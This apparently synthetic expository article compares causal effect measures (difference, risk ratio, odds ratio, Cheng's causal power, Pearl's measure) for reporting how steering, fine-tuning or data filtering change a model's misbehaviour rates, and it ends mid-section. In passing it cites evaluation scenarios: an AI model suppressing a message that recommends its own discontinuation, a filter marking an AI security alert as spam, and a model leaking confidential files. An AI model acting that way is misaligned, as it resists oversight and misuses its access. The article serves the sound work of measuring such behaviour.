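# Choosing causal effect measures for evaluating interventions on learned systems

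## Interventions on a learned system and the two rates they compare

A causal effect measure is a formula that combines two probabilities into one number. The first is the probability of an event when a cause is present, and the second is its probability when the cause is absent or replaced by something else. Epidemiologists use such measures to report what a drug does, and philosophers use them to define how strong a cause is. Developers of machine-learning models need them too, because they often change a trained model to make an undesired behaviour rarer and then have to report how much the change helped. For example, if a language model misbehaves in 10% of test episodes before a change and in 4% after it, an effect measure combines those two rates into a single effect size.

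If an intervention reduces the share of episodes with misbehaviour from 10% to 4%, one developer can report that misbehaviour fell by six percentage points, another that it fell by 60%, and a third that the share of clean episodes rose from 90% to 96%, an increase of less than 7%. All three reports are correct, but readers will come away with different impressions. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, cite medical research from 1992 in which physicians' willingness to treat a patient depended on the scale used to report the same benefit. Later sections discuss how to choose a scale, but first we must define what the 10% and the 4% measure.

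### Observing and intervening

A storm often follows a drop in a barometer's mercury because low atmospheric pressure causes both, so pushing the mercury down by hand doesn't bring rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this example of a spurious correlation and sets out the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced to distinguish observing low mercury from forcing it low. P(storm | mercury low) is the probability of a storm given that somebody has seen the mercury low, while P(storm | do(mercury low)) uses the do-operator to give the probability when somebody has forced it low.

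A causal graph shows the difference between observing a value and setting it. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An observed value arose in the normal way, so it carries information about its causes. An intervention overrides those causes, so we represent it by deleting every arrow into the variable and keeping every arrow out of it. Without an intervention, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. The intervention replaces the factor for the variable it sets and leaves the other factors unchanged.

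An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that customers of a deployed model can switch on a safety setting, and that half of their tasks are risky. On risky tasks the model misbehaves 18% of the time with the setting off and 7% with it on. On ordinary tasks it misbehaves 2% of the time with the setting off and 1% with it on. Customers switch the setting on for 80% of the risky tasks but only 20% of the ordinary ones. An analyst who reads the logs will find misbehaviour in 5.8% of the episodes with the setting on (0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 1%) and in 5.2% of those with it off (0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 2%), and may well conclude that the setting does slight harm. Running every task with the setting on, and then every task with it off, cuts the arrow from the kind of task to the setting. The model then misbehaves on 4% of tasks with the setting on and 10% with it off.

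Effect measures use the second pair of numbers. The treated rate, p1, is the probability of the behaviour when somebody carries out the intervention, and the baseline rate, p0, is its probability when they carry out the alternative.

Statisticians often express the same idea with potential outcomes instead of graphs. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace this framework to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomized experiments and Donald Rubin's extension of it in 1974. Each patient, for example, has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what would happen with the treatment, and Y(0), what would happen without it. Only one of them occurs, so researchers compare averages over many patients. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average of Y(1) is p1 and the average of Y(0) is p0. A language model is easier to study in this respect because a researcher can run the same prompt with and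 without the change, although if the model picks its words partly at random, each run shows only one of its possible responses. The notation also requires the treatment to be a single definite thing. Wang and colleagues give the effect of obesity on heart disease as a classic question that doesn't meet this requirement, because "obesity" does not name one specific treatment. "Fine-tuning for honesty" doesn't either, unless researchers specify the training examples and the length of training.

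### Which variable each intervention sets

In a language model, the causal chain runs roughly as follows. The training data determine the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights and the prompt determine the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes the prompt. The activations determine the probability of each possible next word. Developers can intervene at each stage before the output.

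Data filtering intervenes on the training data. The developer removes some kinds of document and trains a model on the rest, which produces new weights, activations and outputs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out text about AI systems. Their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the data for the main training stage, and they replaced it by resampling from the documents they kept, so the filtered and unfiltered corpora were the same size.

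Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further after its main training, usually on a much smaller set of chosen examples. It leaves the original training data unchanged.

Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, and acts while the model is running. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering methods, describes it as a change from h to h + λv, where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is a fixed direction and λ is the steering strength. The remaining layers then compute as usual from the changed activation. Setting λ to zero gives the original model.

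Steering replaces the activation h with h + λv, which still depends on the prompt through h, so it does not quite fit the picture of deleted arrows. The developer sets the added vector λv, which is zero when the model runs normally. Ablation comes closer to the textbook case. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of what determines the language of a model's answer, removed the activation's component along one direction, so that this coordinate had the same value for every prompt. Causal modelling can handle both kinds of change. Fine-tuning resembles steering, since the new weights are the old ones plus an adjustment.

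These interventions act in different places, but Cai and colleagues point out that each one changes the probability distribution of the model's outputs, and that those distributions can be compared without common internal coordinates. Their reference point is the base model with a fixed decoding procedure, the rule for picking each word from the model's probabilities. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, makes a similar simplification for causes in general. A doctor choosing between migraine drugs, for example, mainly wants to know how often the migraine goes away, and can ignore the route the drug takes through the body. This simplification means that two interventions with the same p0 and p1 count as equally strong, even if one of them works by a mechanism that nobody would trust.

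### Four choices behind the two rates

The claim "Steering lowered misbehaviour from 10% to 4%" is incomplete until the evaluator specifies the contrast, the set of test cases, the event that counts as misbehaviour and the unit. Changing any of these can change the rates.

The contrast is the alternative to the intervention, and it determines p0. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of contrast matters in *Compared to What?*. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they merely paraphrased a sentence of each question, the model changed its answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Compared with paraphrasing, then, swapping gender had almost no additional effect. They still found a clear gender bias under this stricter comparison in a separate task, classifying people's occupations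 from short biographies.

*Steering the Language Axis* applies the same logic to activations. It compares a steering vector with a random vector of the same length, which disturbs the model about as much but points in an unrelated direction. Someone who wants to know whether this particular direction controls the behaviour needs that comparison, but a developer deciding whether to replace the current model with the steered one should compare those two models.

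Both rates are averages over a set of test cases, so the effect can depend on which set is used. Tice and colleagues used two sets of questions, one derived from articles and one from textbooks. Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 31% on the article questions and from 40% to 22% on the textbook questions. The results differed more between the two sets when they added synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems to the training data. The rate rose from 45% to 51% on the article questions, for which they had written matching documents, and stayed at 40% on the textbook questions. Whether the added documents made the model worse therefore depends on which questions matter, and somebody has to specify that.

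The way researchers find their test cases can also distort the comparison. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in their first test environments and had to modify these until some appeared. Suppose a team keeps adjusting its tests until the original model misbehaves in 10% of episodes. Some of that 10% will come from quirks specific to that model in that setting, so almost any change, even an irrelevant one, will tend to lower the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by checking their modifications on randomly chosen configurations and models.

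A rate also depends on which event is counted. "Misbehaviour" is too vague to count, so Järviniemi and colleagues defined it separately for each of their 11 environments. In one, the event is that an AI assistant suppresses a message recommending its own discontinuation; in another, that a spam filter marks a security alert about an AI as spam. The language models that judged the transcripts received a description of the event to look for. The event in Tice and colleagues' test is much more artificial, since the model picks the worse of two written options. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so their 45% does not estimate the share of real conversations in which the model would do something bad. A rate for one event also leaves out the intervention's other effects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in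 three models and found that steering towards one behaviour commonly shifted others.

The unit is what one counts: a prompt, an episode of many prompts, or a whole training run. Suppose the 10% and the 4% are rates per prompt, an episode has 20 prompts, and the model's lapses are independent. Then the share of episodes with at least one lapse falls from about 88% to about 56%. The same intervention on the same model therefore has an effect of six percentage points per prompt and about 32 points per episode.

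The amount of evidence also depends on the unit. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers sampled continuations of mathematical or similar problems and adjusted the standard errors for correlation among continuations of the same problem. Without that adjustment, a hundred continuations of one problem would be counted as a hundred independent observations. The error bars reported by Tice and colleagues describe variation across eight prompt formats. They do not measure how much the result would change if another model were trained on the same filtered corpus, which a developer planning the next training run would want to know. Such repetitions are understandably rare, since each run takes roughly 20,000 GPU-hours.

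### A measure as a function of the two rates

With these choices fixed, there are two numbers to combine, and Sprenger starts from a very general condition on how to combine them. He calls it Generalized Difference-Making. For a cause C, a contrast C′ and an effect E, the strength of the cause must have the form

η(C, E) = f(p\*(E | C), p\*(E | C′)),

where the star marks probabilities after an intervention. In the notation used here this is simply f(p1, p0). The function f has to be continuous. It must not fall when p1 rises and p0 stays fixed, and it must not rise when p0 rises and p1 stays fixed. For an undesired behaviour, then, low values are good news: the more an intervention suppresses the behaviour from a given baseline, the lower (or at least no higher) its value.

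This is a weak requirement. The difference p1 − p0 meets it, and so does p1 on its own, since a function that ignores p0 never rises with it. When the contrast is the absence of the intervention, the condition excludes any formula that depends on a third quantity, such as the share of test episodes in which the intervention was on. Sprenger defends this exclusion with the example of a medical trial, where a drug's strength as a cause should not depend on whether researchers give it to 100 patients and withhold it from 50, or the other way round.

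Many of the functions that remain differ only in scale. Sprenger calls two measures ordinally equivalent if they always put cause-effect pairs in the same order, in which case each is an increasing function of the other. For example, the ratio p1/p0 and the relative change p1/p0 − 1 are 0.4 and −0.6 in the opening case. The second is always the first minus one, so both rank interventions in the same order. Someone who only needs to pick the best of several interventions can use whichever of two ordinally equivalent measures they prefer.

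Other pairs of measures rank the same changes differently. Järviniemi and colleagues compare a rise from 1% to 5% with a rise from 50% to 54%. Both are differences of four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds (the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it does not) by about 5.2, and the second by about 1.2. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer the odds for this reason. No rescaling of the difference could reproduce the ranking by odds, because it would have to give two different values to the same four points.

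## The candidate measures and how they rank the same interventions

Philosophers, psychologists and medical statisticians proposed formulas for combining p1 and p0 long before anyone steered a language model, and some formulas were proposed more than once. *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength* (2011), a chapter by the philosophers Fitelson and Hitchcock, surveys these proposals, including what each one measures and how they relate. Borner, who adapts the list in a dissertation on causal explanation, counts six measures: those of Ellery Eells, Patrick Suppes, Patricia Cheng, David Lewis and I. J. Good, and one named after Francis Galton. Sprenger's version of the list also includes Pearl's measure. Medicine also uses the survival ratio, the odds ratio and the number needed to treat.

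In the table, s is the share of test episodes in which the intervention is on, and log is the natural logarithm.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Value when p1 = p0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl's measure | p1 | 0 to 1 | p0 |
| Suppes' probability raise | p1 − (s·p1 + (1 − s)·p0) | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Difference measure | p1 − p0 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Number needed to treat | 1/(p0 − p1) for a reduction | 1 to infinity | infinite |
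| Risk ratio | p1/p0 | 0 to infinity | 1 |
| Survival ratio | (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) | 0 to infinity | 1 |
| Odds ratio | (p1/(1 − p1)) / (p0/(1 − p0)) | 0 to infinity | 1 |
| Cheng's causal power | (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) | minus infinity to 1 | 0 |
| Good's measure | log((1 − p0)/(1 − p1)) | minus infinity to infinity | 0 |

### Rates and differences

Unlike the other measures, Pearl's involves no comparison. It is the probability of an outcome under an intervention, which Pearl calls a "causal effect." Sprenger (2016), in *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, therefore called it Pearl's causal effect measure, and a year later renamed it the Pearl-Halpern measure because Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern had worked together on the causes of particular events. The measure has no fixed null value. If an intervention does nothing to a model that misbehaves 10% of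 the time, Pearl's measure is 0.10.

Suppes published his theory of causation in 1970. *The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures* (2012) describes it as requiring that a cause come before its effect and raise the effect's probability, after which one checks whether some still earlier event explains the effect better. Later writers measured how much a cause raises the probability by subtracting the overall rate of the effect from its rate under the cause. Because the overall rate includes the episodes in which the cause was present, Suppes' measure equals (1 − s)(p1 − p0), where s is the share of those episodes and p1 and p0 are the rates of the effect with and without the cause. Suppose an intervention lowers misbehaviour from 10% to 4%. Suppes' measure is −3 percentage points if the intervention is on in half of the test episodes, but only −0.6 points if it is on in 90% of them, even though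 it works equally well in both cases. The smaller figure is still useful to a developer who already applies the intervention to a random 90% of episodes, because it is the change in the overall rate they would get by extending it to the rest. Galton's measure, 4s(1 − s)(p1 − p0), also depends on s, and equals the difference p1 − p0 only when s is one half.

The difference measure compares the intervention with its absence, so it does not depend on s. Eells (1991) divided the population into background contexts, each of which holds the other causes of the effect fixed, and defined the measure as the cause's average significance across them. In the previous section's invented example, the safety setting lowers misbehaviour by 11 points on risky tasks and by one point on ordinary tasks. Half the tasks are of each kind, so the average reduction is six points.

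Laupacis and colleagues introduced the number needed to treat in 1988 to make the difference easier to picture. It is the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one bad outcome, or here the number of episodes a developer must run with the intervention to avoid one episode of misbehaviour. For a blood-pressure treatment that prevents strokes, Colnet and colleagues calculate that it is 13 for patients at moderate risk and 167 for patients at mild risk. The measure becomes confusing when the evidence is too thin to rule out a difference of zero. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from a 10-point reduction to a 2-point increase, the number needed to treat starts at 10, rises to infinity as the difference reaches zero, and then falls to a "number needed to harm" of 50. Few people can read such an interval, so it is safer to estimate the difference and convert it at the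 end.

### Ratios

The risk ratio, which epidemiologists call the relative risk, is the usual formalisation of an idea from a 1986 postscript by Lewis. There he extended to chancy events his earlier view that a cause is an event without which the effect would not have happened. The ratio is undefined when p0 is zero, which can happen in safety tests where the original model never misbehaves.

Several authors rescale the risk ratio to make it look more like a difference. Sprenger uses (p1 − p0)/(p1 + p0), which runs from −1 to 1. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) divides by p1 alone and states the same range, but that range is guaranteed only for causes that make the effect more likely. A fall from 10% to 4%, for example, gives −1.5. Both versions rise whenever p1/p0 rises, so they rank interventions in the same order as the risk ratio.

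The survival ratio applies the same division to the episodes without the behaviour. Unlike the other ratios, it is above 1 when the behaviour has become rarer. It goes back to Mindel Sheps, who asked in a 1958 paper whether doctors should count the living or the dead. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2022), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, revive her answer, which is to use the risk ratio when a treatment lowers the risk and the survival ratio when it raises it. Statisticians later built this rule into the switch relative risk.

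Dividing the risk ratio by the survival ratio gives the odds ratio. Medical researchers use it partly because it can be estimated both from studies that follow people until some fall ill and from case-control studies, which start with people who are already ill and examine their past exposures. It also has a symmetry that the other two ratios lack. Colnet and colleagues point out that counting strokes avoided instead of strokes turns the odds ratio into its reciprocal, but turns the risk ratio into the survival ratio. Suppose one laboratory reports how often its model misbehaves and another reports how often its model behaves well. They will agree about which intervention did more if both use odds ratios or differences, but they may disagree if each takes the ratio of the rates it reports.

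### Cheng's causal power and Good's logarithm

Cheng, a psychologist, wanted to know how people judge the strength of a cause that they cannot observe directly. Borner sets out her derivation. Suppose that an effect can come about in two ways: the cause produces it with probability g, or something in the background produces it, which happens with probability p0. If the two operate independently, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

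p1 = g + p0 − g·p0.

Subtracting p0 from both sides gives p1 − p0 = g(1 − p0), so g = (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0). We divide by 1 − p0 because a cause's power can be observed only in cases where the effect would not have occurred anyway.

Borner uses an example from Liljeholm and Cheng with two imaginary trials of a medicine. In the first, none of the 24 people in the control group have a headache, while 6 of the 24 who took the medicine do. The second trial is held somewhere with other causes of headaches, and 16 people in the control group and 22 in the medicine group have one. The difference is 25 percentage points in both trials. Cheng's causal power is 0.25 in the first and 0.75 in the second, where only a third of the people would have been free of headaches without the medicine.

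Good, a statistician, had reached a formula with the same ingredients in 1961 by a quite different route, from a complex set of conditions that he thought a measure of causation should meet. His measure is the logarithm of (1 − p0)/(1 − p1). Since Cheng's formula can be rewritten as 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), both are functions of the survival ratio alone:

Cheng = 1 − survival ratio

Good = −log(survival ratio)

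Cheng = 1 − exp(−Good)

The last line follows from the first two. As Good's measure rises, exp(−Good) falls and Cheng's measure rises, so the two measures always rank causes in the same order. Sprenger credits Fitelson and Hitchcock with noticing this first, and Borner leaves Good's measure out of his table for this reason. The logarithm is still convenient because the values for two successive changes to a model add up.

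Cheng's derivation assumes that the cause can only produce the effect, not prevent it. Most safety interventions are meant to prevent an effect, and when p1 is below p0 the formula gives a negative number, which cannot be a probability. Her theory has a separate formula for this case, called preventive power. If the intervention stops each would-be occurrence with probability q, then p1 = p0(1 − q), so q = 1 − p1/p0, which is one minus the risk ratio. Anyone who ranks interventions by "Cheng's measure" therefore has to specify which formula they mean, because the original formula ranks reductions by the survival ratio and preventive power ranks them by the risk ratio.

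Pearl is also known for three "probabilities of causation", which are easy to confuse with Pearl's measure. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that the effect would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that, in a given case, the effect would be present with the cause and absent without it. Comolatti and Hoel note that if there is no confounding and the cause never prevents the effect in any individual case, these probabilities equal three measures already on the list. The probability of necessity equals their rescaled risk ratio, the probability of sufficiency equals Cheng's causal power, and the probability of necessity and sufficiency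 equals the difference.

### Four invented interventions

The next table applies every measure to four interventions with invented rates. Intervention A lowers the rate of an undesired behaviour from 50% to 40%, B from 10% to 4%, C from 1% to 0.5%, and D from 98% to 90%. For Suppes' measure, each intervention is on in half of the episodes.

| Measure | A (50% to 40%) | B (10% to 4%) | C (1% to 0.5%) | D (98% to 90%) | Strongest reduction first |
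|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference measure | −0.100 | −0.060 | −0.005 | −0.080 | A, D, B, C |
| Suppes' probability raise | −0.050 | −0.030 | −0.0025 | −0.040 | A, D, B, C |
| Number needed to treat | 10 | 16.7 | 200 | 12.5 | A, D, B, C |
| Risk ratio | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.918 | B, C, A, D |
| Odds ratio | 0.667 | 0.375 | 0.497 | 0.184 | D, B, C, A |
| Survival ratio | 1.200 | 1.067 | 1.005 | 5.000 | D, A, B, C |
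| Cheng's causal power | −0.200 | −0.067 | −0.005 | −4.000 | D, A, B, C |
| Good's measure | −0.182 | −0.065 | −0.005 | −1.609 | D, A, B, C |
| Pearl's measure | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.900 | C, B, A, D |

The nine measures rank the four interventions in five different orders. Each intervention comes first in at least one order, and every intervention except B comes last in at least one.

The difference measure depends only on the size of the drop, d = p0 − p1, so A ranks first with ten percentage points and C, which halved a very rare behaviour, ranks last with half a point. The number needed to treat is 1/d, so it gives the same order. Suppes' measure also gives this order, but only because s is the same for all four interventions. If A were on in 80% of episodes and D in 20%, A would score −0.020 and D −0.064, and D would rank above A.

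The risk ratio equals 1 − d/p0, so it depends on the share of the original misbehaviour that the intervention removed. B removed 60% of it, C 50%, A 20% and D about 8%. These percentages are also the values of Cheng's preventive power. C moves from last place to second because its drop, though small, is a large share of its low baseline.

The survival ratio equals 1 + d/(1 − p0), so it instead divides the drop by the share of episodes that were clean before the intervention. Intervention D raised the clean share from 2% to 10%, a factor of five and by far the largest ratio of any intervention. B raised it from 90% to 96%, a factor of 1.07. Even if B had removed the behaviour completely, the factor would have been only 1.11.

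The odds ratio is the risk ratio divided by the survival ratio. It ranks D first because D's survival ratio is 5, followed by B and C because their risk ratios are low. A ranks last because its baseline of 50% is far from both 0% and 100%, so neither ratio is extreme. A given drop in percentage points changes the odds by the smallest factor around 50%. The odds ratio and the risk ratio are always almost identical when the behaviour is rare both before and after the intervention, as with C, where they are 0.497 and 0.500.

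Pearl's measure ranks the interventions by how much misbehaviour remains. C ranks first, but it would have ranked above B even if it had had no effect, because C's model started at 1% and B's finished at 4%.

### When the measures agree

Comolatti and Hoel examined a dozen measures and found that nearly all combine the sufficiency of a cause (p1) and its necessity (1 − p0). The difference, p1 − p0, is sufficiency plus necessity minus one. Cheng's causal power divides this difference by the necessity, and their rescaled risk ratio divides it by the sufficiency. In a simulated system with eight states, most of the measures rose as the transitions between states became more predictable and fell as more states led to the same outcome. They conclude that researchers do not have to settle on a single measure, which would make these disagreements less troubling. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) repeats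 the finding under the name "causal consilience".

The shared ingredients don't settle a ranking. They guarantee that the measures agree in favouring an intervention with both a higher baseline and a lower remaining rate than its rival, but no pair in the table fits that description. The baseline and the remaining rate both fall from D to A to B to C, and in every pair, each intervention ranks higher on at least one measure. Borner instead holds that "causal strength" is ambiguous, that each formula correctly measures its own kind, and that two formulas can give different answers without contradicting each other. Some can still be more useful than others for a given purpose.

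Developers often try several interventions on the same model with the same test cases. In that situation p0 is the same for all of them, and every measure in the table ranks them by p1 (Suppes' measure also needs s to be the same). The choice of measure affects the ranking only when baselines differ, as they do across behaviours, models or sets of test questions. Even then the measures often agree. In Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment, the reduction on the textbook questions (40% to 22%) is stronger on every measure here than the reduction on the article questions (45% to 31%). If the textbook rate had fallen only to 27%, the measures would have disagreed, because the article questions would have had the larger difference (14 points against 13) and the textbook questions the larger relative reduction (32.5% against 31.1%).

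## Pearl's causal effect and the difference measure compared

Philosophers have defended both Pearl's measure, p1, and the difference measure, p1 − p0. Their arguments are easier to follow if we distinguish Pearl's measure from what Pearl calls a causal effect.

### What Pearl calls a causal effect

Pearl's causal effect of X on Y, as restated in *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017), is a function that assigns to each value x the probability distribution of Y after someone sets X to x. If an intervention is either on or off and a behaviour either occurs or doesn't, the function reduces to two rates of the behaviour, p1 with the intervention on and p0 with it off. An evaluator can compute the difference, the risk ratio and the odds ratio from these two rates, but still has to choose among them. *External Validity* (2015), which deals with applying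 experimental results from one population to another, assesses how well a treatment works by comparing the distributions at different treatment levels.

Sprenger's survey keeps only p1 and names this measure after Pearl. There is some basis for this in Pearl's writing, but his usage varies even within one paper. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001), he first writes the total effect of X as P(Y_x = y), the probability that Y takes the value y when somebody sets X to x, which is p1 alone. A page later, he asks how beneficial a drug is to a population and uses the difference between this probability at two treatment levels. His formal definition of the total effect is also a difference, which for a yes-or-no outcome is p1 − p0. He says that a ratio or a proportional difference could serve instead, but he uses the difference because it is "by far the most common measure".

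He needs some comparison because he wants to split a total effect into the parts that travel along different causal paths. One of his examples is a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves encourage thrombosis. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that thrombosis strikes 1 in 10,000 women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill, and 11 in 10,000 who are pregnant, and that the pill adds 2 in 10,000 to either risk. A fifth of the women become pregnant without the pill and none with it. Then

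p0 = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3 per 10,000

p1 = 1 + 2 = 3 per 10,000

and the total effect is zero. For the direct effect, Pearl imagines giving every woman the pill while leaving each pregnancy as it would have been without it. The risk is then 5 per 10,000, two more than the baseline. For the indirect effect, he imagines withholding the pill but letting pregnancies be as rare as the pill would have made them. The risk is then 1 per 10,000, two fewer than the baseline. The two parts cancel, and we can see this only by subtracting the baseline from each. The parts add up so neatly because the pill raises the risk by the same amount whether or not a woman is pregnant. When a treatment interacts with what lies on the path, Pearl's direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total.

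### Subtracting the absence or the average

Eells subtracts the effect's rate without the cause from its rate with the cause, while Suppes subtracts the effect's overall rate. The choice doesn't affect what counts as a cause because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a cause raises the probability of its effect above the average exactly when it raises it above the rate without the cause. Suppes' measure is Eells' difference measure times 1 − s, the share of cases without the cause, so the two have the same sign unless that share is zero.

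But they differ in size, and Sprenger objects that the size of Suppes' measure depends on how researchers divide patients between the drug and control groups. When 100 patients get the drug and 50 do not, Suppes' measure can range only from −1/3 to 1/3. When the group sizes are reversed, it can range from −2/3 to 2/3. The difference from the absence of the cause can range from −1 to 1 in both trials.

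This objection seems decisive for an experiment with two arms. With more than two alternatives, the difference has a similar problem, because "the absence of the cause" is a mixture of the other alternatives. Suppose a developer uses three system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model: A in 10% of episodes, B in 50% and C in 40%. The model misbehaves in 60% of episodes with A, 50% with B and none with C. Without A, the rate is 27.8%, so A's difference is 32 percentage points. Without B, the rate is 12%, so B's difference is 38 points. B looks like the stronger cause of misbehaviour even though the model misbehaves more often with A.

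Sprenger accepts this kind of dependence because the frequencies of the alternatives represent what we are comparing the cause with: a placebo, an older drug, or some mixture of them. That is reasonable if somebody chose the mixture on purpose, but otherwise it is better to name one alternative. Measured against prompt C, A's difference is 60 points and B's is 50.

Suppes' measure may be useful for explaining particular events. Sprenger cites psychological evidence that people judge unusual causes as stronger than usual ones, and the factor 1 − s grows as a cause becomes rarer. But a developer who wants to know what steering does to a model has no reason to include that factor.

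### The case for the treated rate alone

Sprenger prefers the difference, but he also sets out a case for p1. In its opening example, an assassin poisons the king's wine, and a reliable second assassin stands ready to shoot the king if he doesn't drink it. The king drinks and dies. The probability of his death given the poison, p1, is close to 1. The probability without the poison, p0, is also close to 1, because the second assassin would have shot him. The difference is therefore close to zero, even though the poison killed him.

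The second assassin may even be more likely to kill the king than the first. If the poison kills 90% of the time and the gunman 99% of the time, the difference is −9 percentage points, and the poisoning counts as mildly protective on the difference measure. That is correct as advice to the king, who has a better chance of surviving the poison than the gunman, but it is an odd description of what the poison did to him.

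Where nobody is exposed to the yellow fever virus, vaccination hardly changes anyone's risk of the disease, so the difference is again close to zero. We would not normally call the vaccine ineffective for that reason. Poison and vaccines both seem to have a capacity to produce their effects in many circumstances, and a difference measured in one set of circumstances can miss that capacity.

Sprenger also states two formal conditions that favour p1. Effect Production requires that one cause be stronger than another for the same effect exactly when the effect is more probable given the first. If we ask whether drunk driving or bad weather was the stronger cause of an accident, for instance, we may just want to know which made an accident more likely. Pearl's measure meets this condition by definition. Suppes' measure also meets it when the causes are alternative values of one variable, because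 it subtracts the same overall rate from each probability. The measure that subtracts the effect's probability in the absence of the cause can violate the condition, as it did for prompts A and B.

Conditional Equivalence is more demanding. It requires a cause to have the same strength for two effects that are logically equivalent once the cause has occurred. The rationale is that someone who knows the cause occurred can no longer distinguish the two effects.

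Sprenger proves that Conditional Equivalence singles out p1 when the contrast is the whole range of the cause, so that the second input is the overall rate r. By his general condition on measures, causal strength is then some function f(p1, r). For any two overall rates r and r′ compatible with the same p1, we can choose two effects that coincide whenever the cause occurs but differ in frequency when it doesn't, so that one has the overall rate r and the other has r′. Conditional Equivalence says that the cause is equally strong for both effects, so f(p1, r) must equal f(p1, r′). This means that f does not depend on r. Since f also may not fall as p1 rises, it must be p1 or a rescaling of it, provided we also rule out functions that stay flat as p1 rises, such as a constant. The same argument works if the contrast is the absence of the cause, because the two effects can still have different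 rates when the cause is absent.

The proof is short because the condition already contains most of the conclusion. An example from model safety suggests that an evaluator of interventions should not accept the condition. Suppose that a model with access to confidential files uploads one to a public site in 2% of episodes and emails one to an outsider in another 8%, never doing both. A developer disables its email tool, and the uploads continue at 2%. With the tool disabled, "the model leaks a file by upload" and "the model leaks a file by upload or email" are the same event, with a p1 of 2%. Conditional Equivalence therefore requires us to say that the intervention had the same strength for both effects. But we need the baseline rates, 2% and 10%, to see that it did nothing about uploads and cut leaks overall to 2%.

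### Sufficiency and difference-making

Sprenger replies that p1 measures causal sufficiency, or how reliably the effect follows the cause. He is concerned instead with difference-making, or how the effect would change if somebody intervened on the cause. An umbrella is generally sufficient to keep the person carrying it dry, but in a desert we would hesitate to call it a strong cause of staying dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more clear-cut example, in which salt that a sorcerer has hexed always dissolves in water. Here p1 is 1, but hexing makes no difference because ordinary salt dissolves too.

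Sprenger handles the vaccine by specifying the context. Vaccination makes a large difference to the risk of disease among travellers to a region with yellow fever, but almost none among people who stay away from such regions, which is why most of them don't seek it. He adds in a footnote that if the effect we care about is immunity to the virus, vaccination is a very strong cause with or without exposure. The difference measure can therefore express the vaccine's capacity if we choose the right population or the right effect. p1 expresses this capacity less well than it might seem to, because where there is no virus, nearly everyone stays free of yellow fever whether they get the vaccine or a sugar pill.

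Similarly, if we remove the second assassin from the king's case, the difference that the poison makes rises to almost 1. But an investigator must know about the backup before removing it. Someone who only observes a difference near zero cannot tell whether the wine contained a deadly poison or a harmless powder. Neural networks can contain backup components that create the same difficulty, as the section on steering discusses.

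Part of Sprenger's reply is a matter of definition, since he set out to measure difference-making and a measure that ignores p0 cannot do that. He grants that "causal strength" has several senses and claims only that the difference is an excellent default. He was more even-handed in the first version of the paper, from February 2016, where he gave one theorem for Pearl's measure and one for Eells' and argued that no single measure could satisfy all natural constraints. By November of that year, he was arguing for one specific measure. His best argument against p1, which does not rest on the definition, is that people intervene on a cause when they expect a substantial benefit, and the size of the benefit depends on what would have happened anyway.

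Suppose that a model misbehaves in none of 500 test episodes, and again in none of them after a developer adds a steering vector. Pearl's measure is 0, the best possible value. The difference is also 0, but here that means the steering didn't change how often the model misbehaved, so it deserves no credit for the clean record. Pearl's measure gives the rate at which the steered model misbehaves on cases like these, which somebody deciding whether to deploy it needs to know (a later section discusses deployment thresholds). The difference measures how much of the model's good behaviour is due to the steering, which matters to somebody deciding whether the steering is worth using.

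Relying on p1 alone can also conceal harm. If the steering instead raises misbehaviour from 0% to 0.5%, its p1 is still lower than the 1% that another intervention achieves on a model that started at 30%. The harmful intervention then ranks above the very effective one, even though the differences are +0.5 and −29 points respectively. A small test could miss such harm whichever measure the developer uses, because observing no misbehaviour in 500 independent episodes is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

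### Sufficiency and necessity as degrees of causation

Sprenger leaves open whether the difference is also the right measure for assigning responsibility, which means judging how much somebody contributed to an event that has already happened. Philosophers disagree about this. Carolina Sartorio distinguishes two criteria for how much a cause contributes. A cause contributes more under the necessity criterion the closer it comes to being necessary for the effect, and more under the sufficiency criterion the closer it comes to being sufficient.

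Sara Bernstein devised two murder cases on which the criteria disagree. In each, two assassins who don't know of each other shoot the same victim, who dies. One bullet is enough to kill the victim in the first case, but it takes two in the second. The table gives the probability of death from one assassin's point of view, depending on what the other does.

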